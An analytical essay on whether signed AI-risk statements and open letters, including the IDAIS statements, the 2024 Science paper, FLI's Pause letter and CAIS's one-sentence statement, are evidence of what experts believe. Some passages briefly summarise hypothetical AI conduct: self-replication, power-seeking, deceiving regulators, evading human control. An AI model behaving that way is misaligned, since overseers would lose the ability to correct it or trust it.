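# Curated expert statements and mass-signature letters as evidence of what AI experts believe about risk

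## What a signature can show about expert opinion

Since 2023, scientists and campaign groups have issued public statements warning that advanced artificial intelligence could do harm on a very large scale. Newspapers and legislators often cite these statements as evidence of what experts believe. Most of that evidence comes from the signatures, which organisers gather in quite different ways.

A *curated statement* carries only the names of people whom its organisers invited for their expertise or standing. Examples include the statements of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, and "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress", a 25-author paper published in *Science* in May 2024. Organisers of a *restricted sign-on statement* write a text and open it to a defined group. In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit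 in San Francisco, opened a one-sentence statement about the risk of extinction from AI to AI scientists and other notable figures. An *open-signup letter* lets any member of the public sign through a form, usually with some later checking of names. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy organisation, collected more than 30,000 names this way for its March 2023 call to pause the training of the most powerful AI systems.

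A reader of a signed statement or letter can ask how many experts hold the view and whether the view is true. Experts can widely agree on something false. For about thirty years from the mid-1950s, medical researchers wrongly agreed that excess stomach acid caused peptic ulcers. Miller's *When is consensus knowledge based?* describes how Barry Marshall had to infect himself with the responsible bacteria in 1984, and cure himself with antibiotics, to shake the consensus. An accurate count of medical opinion in 1970 would have shown what researchers believed, but it would have misled anyone who relied on it to learn what causes ulcers.

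### Counting experts without a denominator

Suppose a field has 100,000 researchers and some organisers want 25 signatures on a warning. If 1% of the field agrees with the text, there are 1,000 possible signers, and if 60% agrees, there are 60,000. The organisers can find 25 signers in either case, so a reader who sees only the list learns almost nothing about whether support is 1% or 60%.

This is a *selection effect*, a distortion that arises because the people heard from differ from the whole group in the opinion being studied. It can happen without dishonesty, because organisers of a warning look for people who want to give it.

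The list lacks a *denominator*, the number of people whom the organisers asked or who could have signed. Suppose the organisers had invited 40 researchers at random and 25 had signed. That result would fit 60% support, which would produce about 24 signatures on average, but would be extremely unlikely with 1% support, which would produce fewer than one. If the organisers had instead needed 2,500 random invitations to get the same 25 signatures, the natural estimate of support would be 1%.

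Without that number, signatures give only a minimum level of support. Twenty-five genuine names show that at least 25 researchers, or 0.025% of the imagined field of 100,000, were willing to sign the text. Even that minimum is a rough measure of agreement, since people sign with reservations, or to support a cause whose wording they would have changed. Signatures give no maximum, because the researchers who did not sign include opponents, people who never heard of the text, people who agreed with most of it but objected to one clause, and people who worried about their employer. A very long list doesn't help much by itself. If an open-signup letter has 30,000 names, someone has to count the experts among them before it can give a minimum for expert support.

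The minimum level of support that signatures establish is more informative when the group is small. If 25 of the hundred most-cited researchers in a field have signed, at least a quarter of that group are willing to support the text, however the organisers found them. A curated statement can therefore refute the claim that no serious researcher holds a view, but it cannot establish that most researchers hold it.

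### When another name adds evidence

Twenty-five expert signatures are better evidence than one that a view is true only if the other 24 signers contribute some judgment of their own. The philosopher Alvin Goldman gave this problem its standard form in *Experts* (2001), where he asks how a novice who cannot judge the subject directly should choose between experts who disagree, and whether the novice may simply side with the larger camp. His main counterexample is a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. A thousand followers add no evidence beyond the guru's word, even though each of them is exactly as reliable as the guru.

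The argument behind the example is a short piece of probability. Call the disputed claim H. The evidential force of one expert's belief in H is a ratio: the probability that this expert, X, would believe H if H were true, divided by the probability that X would believe it if H were false. When a second expert, Y, turns out to agree, the novice multiplies by a further ratio:

P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is true) / P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is false)

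For a blind follower, both probabilities equal 1, so the novice multiplies by 1 and his or her confidence in H doesn't change. Goldman's result also applies to people who don't always follow X. Y might agree with X only 80% of the time, or 40%, and still add nothing if the percentage is the same whether H is true or false. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". A further expert adds weight only if he or she is more likely to agree when the claim is true than when it is false.

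In an invented example, X has an 80% chance of believing H if H is true and a 20% chance if it is false, a likelihood ratio of 4. A novice who starts at 50% confidence in H moves to 80% on learning that X believes it. If a second expert of the same quality reaches the same view independently, the ratio rises to 16 and the novice's confidence to 94%. If the second expert would instead agree with X 90% of the time when H is true and 60% of the time when it is false, the novice's confidence rises only to 86%. If the second expert simply follows X, it stays at 80%.

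Experts can talk to each other and still be *independent* in this sense. Goldman says Y may reach the belief without relying on X, for example by running a separate experiment. Y may also start from X's reasons, look for objections that X never considered, and find that they fail. An AI researcher who tried hard to refute a famous colleague's argument before signing has therefore added evidence. Readers can't tell from the signature whether the researcher did this or signed because the colleague had, which would be closer to what the follower does.

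Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, argues that Goldman's principle is false in general and that the formal argument for it depends on an illegitimate assumption. *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, a survey of the dispute by Alves and Posselt, explains in detail the reply that followers may have chosen carefully whom to follow. People who repeat a forecaster's prediction may be bad meteorologists but good judges of meteorologists, in which case their deference is evidence that the forecaster is competent, and so indirect evidence about the weather. Coady ends with a qualified defence of giving weight to the number of experts on each side, but grants that Goldman's principle points towards something important. Economists study it as information cascades, in which people copy the choices they see others make and later choices add little new information.

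The reply is a good one for weather but weaker for AI catastrophe. People can identify a good weather forecaster by comparing past forecasts with the weather that followed, but no researcher has a comparable record on whether AI systems will escape human control. A signer's trust in a senior colleague may still reflect sound judgement of that colleague's general ability, though this is weaker support than a record on the question itself.

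Barnett's *Belief Dependence* keeps part of each position. It argues that the weight of a second opinion depends on how well an observer could have predicted it from the first, leaving aside what the second person actually concluded. Barnett imagines two methods of telling a chick's sex, each 90% reliable and impossible to misapply. Dawn uses one and judges a chick female, while millions of people use the other and judge it male. Barnett argues that an onlooker should consider the two answers equally likely. Although none of the millions copied anyone, they were certain to agree with each other and so count as one. Researchers who reason from the same few arguments and published experiments could be in a similar position, though human reasoning is far less mechanical than the chick method. Barnett also agrees that when Coady's careful follower assesses a source favourably, that assessment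 is evidence. But once an observer knows that the follower trusts the source, the follower's subsequent agreement with it adds no further evidence.

The existence of a list of 25 signers is weak evidence for H if the organisers kept inviting people until they had 25 names. They would reach 25 whether H is true or false, as long as the field has enough believers in either case. The signers' reasons may be excellent evidence, but a reader can only tell by examining them.

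### How many independent opinions a list is worth

Most real experts are only partly independent of each other, and Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, offer a way to count them. They consider advisers who each estimate some quantity and whose errors may run in the same direction. They show that a set of dependent advisers is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, and that the upper limits "tend to be remarkably low".

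*Why Are Experts Correlated?*, a later paper on agreement between judges, describes the comparison. Take a decision maker who consults n experts, every pair of whom correlate to the same degree, ρ (the Greek letter rho, here running from 0 for no shared error to 1 for identical error). Work out how much uncertainty remains. Then ask how many wholly independent experts would have left the same amount. The answer is

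n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If each expert's error has variance σ² and each pair of errors has correlation ρ, the average of n estimates has an error variance of σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. The average of m independent estimates has an error variance of σ²/m. The two are equal when m = n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ).

The calculation assumes that all the experts are equally accurate, that every pair shares the same ρ, and that their errors have no consistent bias in one direction.

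Now assume a ρ of 0.3. Twenty-five signers count as 25/8.2, or about 3.05, independent opinions, and thirty thousand count as about 3.33. The total never exceeds 1/ρ, however long the list grows. The second signer adds about half an independent opinion, and the twenty-sixth adds about a hundredth of one. Morrison and Schmittlein (1991) likewise conclude in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have* that one more correlated expert usually adds very little.

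| Assumed ρ | 25 signers are worth | 30,000 signers are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 30,000 |
| 0.01 | 20.2 | 99.7 |
| 0.1 | 7.35 | 10.0 |
| 0.3 | 3.05 | 3.33 |
| 0.5 | 1.92 | 2.00 |

Nobody has measured ρ for AI experts. The 0.3 is illustrative, and the table shows that the result depends heavily on it. Measuring ρ would require comparing experts' mistakes on a set of questions they had answered before the outcomes were known. Observed agreement can't replace this measurement, because experts who are usually right will often agree for that reason. Barnett points out that two people who are each correct five times in six will reach the same answer at least two-thirds of the time. Borrowing a figure from another profession would also be unsafe, since *Why Are Experts Correlated?* reports large differences between fields in how much judges agree.

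The formula also fits signatures imperfectly. It applies to numerical estimates from advisers who weren't chosen for their answers, whereas a signature records agreement from someone who may well have been chosen for agreeing. The assumption that everyone is equally accurate is particularly generous for an open-signup letter, where a professor of machine learning and someone with no expertise each count once. However, a wide letter might reach experts who have less in common, which can matter more than the number of signers. Thirty thousand signers at a ρ of 0.1 would be worth about three times as much as 25 at 0.3.

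### What a group accepts and what its members believe

It is not quite safe to assume that someone who signs a jointly written document believes the text. Miller, following the philosopher Margaret Gilbert, describes a consensus as joint acceptance, in which the members agree to let a claim stand as the group's position and to defend it when they speak for the group, whether or not each of them believes it.

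John Beatty's *Masking Disagreement among Experts* (2006) examines how far a joint expert statement can diverge from the experts' own views. It describes a group of scientists who had to agree on a maximum acceptable dose of radiation, and who had to weigh the value of consensus against that of reporting their disagreement accurately. The US National Academy of Sciences published their report, *The Biological Effects of Atomic Radiation*, in 1956. According to Miller's summary of the case, the leading geneticists who drafted it disagreed in major ways about safe levels and kept their disagreement out of the text. They feared that physicists would claim authority over radiation safety if the geneticists looked divided, and they thought the public coped badly with scientific uncertainty.

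Scientists who draft a warning about AI could face similar temptations, but that doesn't mean their statements exaggerate. Compromise wording can fall between what the most doubtful and most worried signers wanted, so a joint text may understate some signers' alarm. Readers learn what the group could agree to publish, but they would need the members' separate answers to learn how individual beliefs varied around it.

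Miller nonetheless thinks consensus can be a sign of knowledge, and disagrees with Goldman on a point that favours curated statements. People who argue a question through together often reach a sounder conclusion than any of them would alone, even though their views then depend on one another, and large groups gain from dividing up the work. Days of discussion before signing therefore do not count against a statement. Miller asks whether shared knowledge explains the agreement better than luck, common bias or a wish to show a united front. It is likely to when three conditions all hold, each of which is a matter of degree.

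One condition is *social calibration*, which requires the parties to use the same standards of evidence and the same basic scheme for describing the subject. Miller's example of failure is the 1994 United Nations population conference in Cairo. According to one scholar, the consensus in the conference document held because terms such as "family planning" stayed open to different interpretations. "Loss of control" over AI could also mean different things to different people. Another condition, *apparent consilience of evidence*, requires that varied lines of evidence all appear to support the same conclusion. For AI risk, these might include experiments on present systems and theoretical arguments about future ones.

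The remaining condition is *social diversity*, which Miller defends with a thought experiment. Suppose several kinds of study agree that passive smoking does not cause lung cancer, and we then learn that tobacco companies supported all of them. The companies' money now explains the agreement better than knowledge does, even though the evidence looks as varied as before. The parties to a consensus should therefore differ in their employers, funding and background, which guards against both obvious biases and those nobody has thought of. For AI, this means that agreement between Chinese and Western scientists, or between company employees and academics with no stake in the companies, carries more weight than a long list of people who trained in the same few laboratories or depend on the same funders.

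But Miller's conditions apply to a consensus, by which Miller means very wide agreement across a research community, with dissent at most on the margins, as with the view that HIV causes AIDS. A curated statement could have signers from many countries and disciplines even if only 1,000 people in a field of 100,000 agreed with it. Before anyone can ask whether a consensus on AI risk reflects knowledge, there has to be evidence that AI researchers broadly agree, and a list of signatures can't provide it because it doesn't show what share of them agree.

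## The International Dialogues on AI Safety and the Science paper

In October 2023, four scientists brought Chinese and Western colleagues together at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, to discuss the dangers of advanced AI. Two of them, Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University in Beijing, hold the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. The other two were Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu. The meeting was the first of five International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). All four organizers later co-wrote the 2024 *Science* paper, which has 25 authors.

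### How a Dialogue produces a statement

The organisers invite the participants, who talk for a few days, agree on a text and take it to people with power. In Beijing, the scientists discussed research and regulation on the first day and finished with a statement, which they presented to senior Chinese officials and chief executives on the second. The officials "expressed enthusiasm", according to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, the organisers' own account of the series. FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI safety, reported in *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024) that the text again took up the first half of the event in Venice. Ya-Qin Zhang said there that many governments, including China's, had drawn on the statements when making policy. Zhang is a convenor, though, and named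 no particular law or rule.

The Safe AI Forum runs the series. Its founders, Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk, helped arrange the Ditchley meeting. The Forum began as a project within FAR.AI and became independent in late 2024, as FAR.AI recounts in *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*. It takes no money from corporate AI laboratories, according to FAR.AI's page on the *International Dialogues on AI Safety*.

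Heide also co-wrote *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023), a guide for organisers of such meetings, published on the day the Ditchley signatories released their statement. It draws on the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed nuclear arms. It advises organisers to pick participants who will "engage constructively", for instance because they are keen to work with others on AI safety. If the main group deadlocks, facilitators can split it into working groups, which may make it easier to find a shared position.

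This advice is sensible for diplomacy, but following it gives a poor sample of expert opinion, because researchers who think AI catastrophe is a fantasy will rarely seem keen to attend a three-day meeting on preventing it. The guide is general and doesn't describe how guests were chosen for any particular Dialogue, but it does show what one of the main organisers considered a good guest list.

### Five statements

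Nineteen people signed a statement at Ditchley Park, at a meeting the organisers now call IDAIS-Oxford. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) gives the text in English and Chinese. The signatories wanted governments to register models above a certain capability, require independent audits and define *red lines*, meaning behaviours or capabilities that no AI system should have. Any system that crossed a red line would have to be shut down immediately, along with every copy. They also called on leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety.

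They were much less definite about the danger itself. They wrote that AI "may pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades". People who put the chance of catastrophe at 1% and people who put it at 50% could both sign that sentence. The wording is hedged twice, because a risk is already only a chance of harm and "may" makes the risk itself uncertain. The Chinese version drops one of the hedges by using 将 ("will") where the English has "may". This may only be a translator's choice, but it leaves unclear which of two slightly different claims the 19 people agreed to.

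The demands don't show the signers' estimates of the risk either. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% may still think it worth spending a third of R&D budgets to reduce it.

Twenty-four people signed in Beijing in March 2024. In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), they kept "may pose" but said what the red lines should be. No AI system should:

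- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance, which also rules out building new systems of similar or greater ability;
- take actions that unduly increase its own power and influence;
- substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions;
- be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial loss or equivalent harm;
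- be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about how likely or able it is to cross the other lines.

The signatories wanted developers to prove that their systems would not cross these lines, and wanted countries to open their markets only to AI from places with adequate rules. They also repeated the demand for a third of R&D budgets. Their statement is far more specific than the Ditchley text, although words such as "unduly" still leave room for disagreement. For example, signers could disagree about whether many commercially successful AI agents would cross the line on power or none would.

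In Venice, in September 2024, 31 people signed IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), which has three proposals:

- Emergency preparedness agreements would commit national safety authorities to register models, report incidents and plan for disasters together.
- A safety assurance framework would require developers to make a *safety case*, an evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough, before deploying a model above set capability thresholds.
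- International funds would pay for independent safety research and for ways to check what developers, and eventually other states, claim about their AI systems.

This text no longer includes the figure of one third. The signatories asked instead that the funds grow to "a significant fraction" of world spending on AI R&D. They wrote that loss of control or malicious use "could lead to catastrophic outcomes for all of humanity", which is no more precise than "may pose". They also wrote that "experts agree" AI surpassing human intelligence is likely within decades, but the signatures of 31 invited people cannot establish what a whole profession believes.

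The two most recent statements are easier to test. Thirty-two signatories wrote in Shanghai in July 2025 that some AI systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity" to undermine their creators' efforts to control them, a claim other researchers can check against experiments. The signatories also asked for rigorous safety evaluations, red lines that outsiders can verify, and systems designed to be safe from the start.

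The participants at the April 2026 London meeting turned to the misuse of AI for cyberattacks and biological weapons. They wrote that, on current trends, non-state actors "with minimal capacity" will gain "certain state-level cyberattack capabilities" within a year, or by April 2027. Tsinghua University's Chinese-language news page *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (2026) carries both the English original and an official Chinese translation. The English version puts trillions of dollars and millions of lives at stake, while the Chinese version has hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives.

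Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also expects AI to accelerate the threat. It forecasts that by 2028 attackers will probably use AI to exploit known weaknesses in old technology across critical infrastructure, according to *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, from the British defence think tank RUSI. The London forecast gives an earlier date but concerns different abilities, so the two don't contradict each other. The agency's chief executive also said that far too many serious incidents are still possible because "the fundamentals are not in place", which fits the London signatories' complaint that societies are unprepared.

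The London forecast will be hard to prove wrong because of the word "certain", which a single technique that once belonged to states might satisfy. Even if the forecast clearly came true, it would be stronger evidence of the signatories' judgement about cyberattacks than of their judgement about whether humans will lose control of AI.

### What the Science paper argues

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024) is long enough to include an argument that the Dialogue statements mostly leave out. *Science* published the paper online on 20 May 2024, the day before governments met in Seoul for a summit on AI.

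"Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" begins with the race between companies to build AI that matches or exceeds people at most mental work. It says "we must take seriously the possibility" that they will succeed within this decade or the next. Developers cannot yet give such systems the goals they intend. Training rewards usually capture only part of the intended objective, and training data never cover every situation a system will meet. A capable system with the wrong goal could win people's trust, acquire money, copy itself across servers and exploit weaknesses in the software that runs banks and armies.

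People might also hand over control without any plotting by AI. A company that pays humans to check its AI's decisions may lose to a competitor that doesn't. "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" says that losing control in either way "could culminate in a large-scale loss of life", and in the marginalisation or extinction of humanity. These are the *extreme risks* of the title. Because the paper gives an argument rather than a bare warning, a critic can reject a specific step and say why.

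"Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" calls on companies and public funders to put at least a third of their AI R&D budgets into safety, as the Ditchley and Beijing signatories did. It estimates that only 1–3% of AI publications are about safety. It also calls on developers to make safety cases, as the aviation and medical device industries do, and on governments to adopt rules that take effect automatically when AI reaches certain capabilities. These rules would impose strict requirements if progress is fast and relax them if it is slow.

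"Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" proposes these triggers partly because they are politically feasible when people disagree about the pace of AI. Someone who expects dangerous systems in three years and someone who expects them in thirty can support the same rule, so a co-author's support for the plan is weak evidence of that person's forecast.

### A consensus paper about a lack of consensus

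The text changed considerably between its first appearance in October 2023 and publication. The first version, *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023), described itself as a "short consensus paper". It had 24 authors (Trevor Darrell of Berkeley joined later) and already contained the one-third demand, but no safety cases or automatic triggers. In that version, governments were to be ready to "pause" the development of exceptionally capable systems. In the author's version of the *Science* paper, they must be ready to "halt" both development and deployment.

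The abstract of that later version still contains the words "short consensus paper" but adds that there is a lack of consensus about exactly how extreme risks arise and how to manage them. This is consistent, since the 25 authors can agree with each other even if their field does not. In the published abstract, Bengio and colleagues drop the phrase "consensus paper" and report a lack of consensus only about how to manage the risks. Someone who reads only that abstract could easily conclude that researchers agree on how the risks arise, which the authors had earlier denied.

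The University of Oxford's press release *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks*, issued the same day, was less careful. It restored the phrase "expert consensus paper" and changed the authors' "could" to "a very real chance" that unchecked AI leads to mass death or extinction. Many people will have read the argument in this form, with a higher probability than the 25 authors had endorsed.

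### Who signed, and how often

The names on the five Dialogue statements and the *Science* paper overlap, so the documents don't come from six separate groups of experts reaching the same view, though officials and journalists could easily read them that way.

| Statement | Signatories | Signed an earlier Dialogue statement | *Science* authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford (Ditchley Park), 2023 | 19 | – | 6 |
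| Beijing, 2024 | 24 | 11 | 8 |
| Venice, 2024 | 31 | 16 | 6 |
| Shanghai, 2025 | 32 | 21 | 8 |

These figures come from IDAIS's published lists. The 106 signatures belong to 58 people, and two-thirds of the Shanghai signatories had signed before. Eight of the paper's 25 authors signed at least one of the first three statements: Bengio, Hinton, Yao, Russell, Ya-Qin Zhang, Dawn Song, Lan Xue and Gillian Hadfield. All eight signed in Beijing, ten weeks before the paper came out. Qiqi Gao became the ninth by signing in Shanghai. FAR.AI's list adds Zhang and Song to the Venice signatories, which would raise that row to eight authors but leave the total unchanged.

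The one-third demand therefore has much less independent support than its repetition suggests. It appears in the Ditchley statement, the first version of the paper, the Beijing statement and the *Science* paper. Bengio, Yao, Russell, Zhang, Song and Hadfield put their names to all four. Citing the documents as four separate endorsements counts each of these people four times.

The lists include people who are not AI scientists. Among the Venice signatories are Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court. Four employees of the Safe AI Forum also signed, as did the president of the Berggruen Institute, which co-hosted the meeting. Xin Chen, a PhD student in Zurich, signed in Oxford, Venice and Shanghai. Robinson joined the Venice meeting on its second day, when the scientists presented a text based on the first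 day's discussions, so even a jointly drafted statement may have signatories who had little part in writing it.

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, published in *Science*, lists the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, a Nobel laureate in economics, among its 25 authors, although the Oxford press release begins by calling them all "leading AI scientists". Kahneman's career-long research on how people misjudge risk is relevant to the subject but doesn't help much in predicting what neural networks will do. He died in March 2024, before publication. In a comment under a forum post announcing the paper, someone involved apparently defended keeping his name and recalled that the other authors had no further round of approval for the final edits either.

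Former presidents and judges can legitimately sign these statements, since they may know more than computer scientists about whether a treaty would work. But anyone counting the AI researchers who support a technical claim has to exclude these signatories first.

### What the agreement can establish

The documents are still much better evidence than an anonymous petition. Their signatories and authors include several of the people who created modern AI, and they have staked their reputations on detailed claims that colleagues can dispute. Some also signed against their apparent commercial interests. The chief executive of the Chinese AI developer Zhipu AI and the head of research at ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, signed the Beijing statement, with its demands for registration and proof of safety. Sam Bowman of Anthropic signed in Venice and Shanghai.

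The agreement between Chinese and Western scientists matters most. About half of the Beijing signatories came from China. If only American or only Chinese scientists had called for limits on AI, readers in the other country might suspect a plan to hold them back. National advantage is a weaker explanation for a statement that both groups signed. The statement also shows that the fear of losing control of AI is not confined to the West.

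Two things reduce the weight of this agreement. Guest and colleagues warn that closer ties to government may limit what Chinese participants can say, and the officials' warm reception in Beijing suggests that signing there carried little political risk. The *Science* paper also adds less international support than its author list suggests, because its four authors at Chinese institutions, Yao, Zhang, Xue and Gao, have all signed Dialogue statements.

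The larger objection is that organisers chose whom to invite and published no list of those who refused, so readers cannot tell what proportion of the experts approached agreed. Beatty's account of the radiation scientists suggests that the invited experts may also have disagreed more than their joint text shows.

The 2018 Turing Award went to Bengio, Hinton and Yann LeCun for their work on deep learning, the method behind today's AI systems, and not for their opinions about catastrophe. Bengio and Hinton co-wrote the *Science* paper, while LeCun has publicly dismissed the idea that AI threatens human survival. Two of the three winners therefore support the paper's concerns. The paper's list of 25 authors cannot provide a proportion like this because it has no known denominator, but three people are a very small group. If they were a random sample of leading researchers, the standard 95%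 confidence interval for support among all such researchers would run from about 9% to 99%. They are not a random sample, and Bengio and Hinton have been close colleagues for decades.

Bengio also chaired the International AI Safety Report 2026, which is a synthesis of research rather than a joint statement. More than 100 experts from over 30 countries produced it for the British government, and they left policy recommendations outside its scope, according to AI Governance Tracker's *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A synthesis can describe disputes that a joint statement would have to avoid through careful wording. The first edition, published in January 2025, reported that some experts considered loss of control implausible, some considered it likely, and others thought it a modest possibility that deserved attention because the harm would be so severe. The passage does not give the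 number of experts who held each view.

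## Open-signup letters and what their signatories meant

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) let anyone sign its Pause letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), through a form under the text, whereas the Dialogues' organisers chose whom to invite. FLI called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and wanted governments to impose one if the companies would not. Laboratories and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols, and independent experts would audit compliance.

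FLI's reasons for a pause included machine-made propaganda, the loss of fulfilling jobs, nonhuman minds that might replace us, and "loss of control of our civilization". It also called for new regulators, watermarks on synthetic content and legal liability for harm. Someone who worried only about fake news could sign next to someone who expected extinction, and the list of signatures would not show the difference.

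Staff at the Future of Life Institute (FLI) wrote the pause letter after consulting Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and the heads of several AI organisations, according to *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). The other signatories first heard of it when FLI asked them to sign. FLI had personally approached hundreds of them, all researchers and industry figures, in the weeks before publication. The best-known open-signup letter about AI therefore began much as a curated statement does, but FLI then opened the list to everyone else.

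### False names and uncertain totals

Before the press embargo lifted, Bill Gates and Sam Altman were listed among the top signatories, though neither had signed. Altman is OpenAI's chief executive, so his listing implied that he was asking his own company to stop work. Gorrell reports in *"Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today* that Anthony Aguirre, FLI's vice-president, said FLI had removed both names and tightened its vetting. After publication, Altman's name reappeared, and the rapper Ja Rule's name appeared too.

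Vice's *The Open Letter to Stop 'Dangerous' AI Race Is a Huge Mess* reports that other impostors signed as the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, and as Yann LeCun. LeCun's false signature is the most serious for anyone using the list as evidence of expert opinion, because a reader who trusted the list would have counted one of the field's most prominent sceptics as a supporter and thought that two of the three 2018 Turing Award winners backed a pause.

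The Future of Life Institute (FLI) blamed the false signatures on malicious signers and on people who had shared the letter on social media before the embargo ended. It stopped displaying new names while its staff caught up, and said that everyone at the top of the list was genuine. FLI now says that every published signature on its open letters has to pass email verification, spam and duplicate filters, and staff review. For a "verified" signature, FLI has also been in direct contact with the person or found a public declaration of support. These checks should catch another fake signature like the one in Altman's name, but none of the listed steps confirms that a person who claims to be a machine learning researcher is one.

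Published totals for the letter vary widely. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* gives more than 1,800 signatures on 31 March 2023, while Vice's article about the same week gives more than 30,000. A study from that spring gives over 50,000. FLI's figures have been consistent since then. A year after publication, Aguirre (2024) reported more than 30,000 signatures in *The Pause Letter*, and FLI's counter stood at 31,810 in August 2026.

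The most likely explanation is that the larger early figures count forms received, while the others count names that FLI had checked and displayed. In a notice under the letter in its first days, FLI said it was still collecting signatures but had paused displaying them. None of these sources explains the gap, so this explanation is a guess. If it is right, more than a third of some 50,000 submissions never reached the final list.

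The number of experts is harder still to establish. The Future of Life Institute's FAQ page lists over 1,800 chief executives and over 1,500 professors, without giving the size of the companies or the professors' subjects. Together they would make up about a tenth of the final list. The institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) nevertheless describes the 30,000 signers as "experts, researchers, industry figures and other leaders", although the form had been open to people who were none of these.

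FLI also supported its letter by citing researchers who had not signed it. Reuters reported that four of them publicly objected. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", one of the cited papers, warns about large language models, but its co-author Emily Bender said the harms it describes come from concentrated power and a polluted information ecosystem, and have never been about "too powerful AI". Max Tegmark, FLI's president, replied that a citation claims support only for the sentence it is attached to. That is how academic citation normally works. But the sentence citing her paper asserted that AI with "human-competitive intelligence" could pose profound risks, "as shown by extensive research", and Bender disputed that her research showed this.

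### Why people signed

Some signatories qualified their support almost immediately. Emad Mostaque, then chief executive of Stability AI, tweeted that a six-month pause probably wasn't the best idea. FLI answered on its FAQ page that signatories didn't have to agree "a hundred percent".

In *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) tried to learn how far the early signatories agreed. They emailed the first hundred with publicly available addresses. They also emailed nearly every early signatory with a link to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where Struckman and Kupiec were studying, because those emails were sure to arrive. Their 143 emails produced 37 contributions, 21 through interviews and the rest through a form. The interviewees lived on five continents and included retired academics, active researchers, law professors and chief executives.

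Almost none of them had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. Most did not accept the letter's apocalyptic scenario either. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates, a research director at Northeastern University, thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. One anonymous signatory hadn't read the whole letter.

They signed anyway because they wanted to be heard. Some hoped to give companies an excuse for caution, believing that each was racing only because the others were. Others were addressing governments. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, said that a thousand signatures wouldn't make a difference but regulators would. Many just wanted the public to pay attention, and Baeza-Yates expected the famous names to attract that attention.

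Most of their own worries were more immediate than extinction. Vardi expected more and better phishing emails. Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist in South Africa, feared that criminals would clone voices to fake kidnappings, and that mass unemployment could end in violence. Others mentioned emotional attachment to chatbots, the treatment of low-paid workers who label data, and companies more powerful than most states. A few feared extinction. James Koppel, a software researcher, argued that even a 1% chance of it would be enough reason not to build more powerful systems.

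The signatories agreed that AI was moving too fast and that the free market could not be left to manage it. A signature on the Pause letter is therefore fairly good evidence that an expert wanted more caution in 2023, but poor evidence that they expected a catastrophe.

This was a student paper for an MIT course. It was not peer reviewed, and it mostly reports results as "few", "many" or "almost none". At least one person quoted at length, a former Microsoft executive, had not signed the letter. About three-quarters of the people emailed did not contribute, and they may have differed from those who did, for example because people with reservations were keener to explain themselves. If, for example, 30 of the 37 contributors rejected the apocalyptic scenario, the share among all 143 signatories could be anywhere from 21%, if everyone who did not contribute accepted it, to 95%, if none of them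 did. The study still shows that some prominent experts signed a text they largely disagreed with, because a few clear cases are enough to establish that.

There seems to be no comparable study of people who signed curated statements, but Rosman's description of signing, "You weigh it up", could apply equally to someone deciding whether to sign one at the end of a three-day meeting.

### One sentence, and 1,386 employees

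In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety avoided the problem of a long text by asking people to sign a single sentence. The *Statement on AI Risk* calls for treating the "risk of extinction from AI" as a global priority, alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. The page labels each signatory either an "AI Scientist" or an "Other Notable Figure", which makes the experts much easier to count than on FLI's list. Altman and Gates, whose names impostors had put on the Pause letter, did sign this statement.

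According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the organisers verified signatories by email or personal contact. Unusually for organisers of such a statement, they also volunteered that no leaders from Meta had signed.

This statement is short, which gives signatories less to disagree with, but like the Dialogue statements, it omits how likely they think extinction is. The press release's headline nevertheless described top scientists as warning of a "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War", a claim about the size of the risk that nobody had signed. The release also credits the coalition with "establishing" the risk as one of the world's most important problems, though the signatures show only that the signatories believed it was one.

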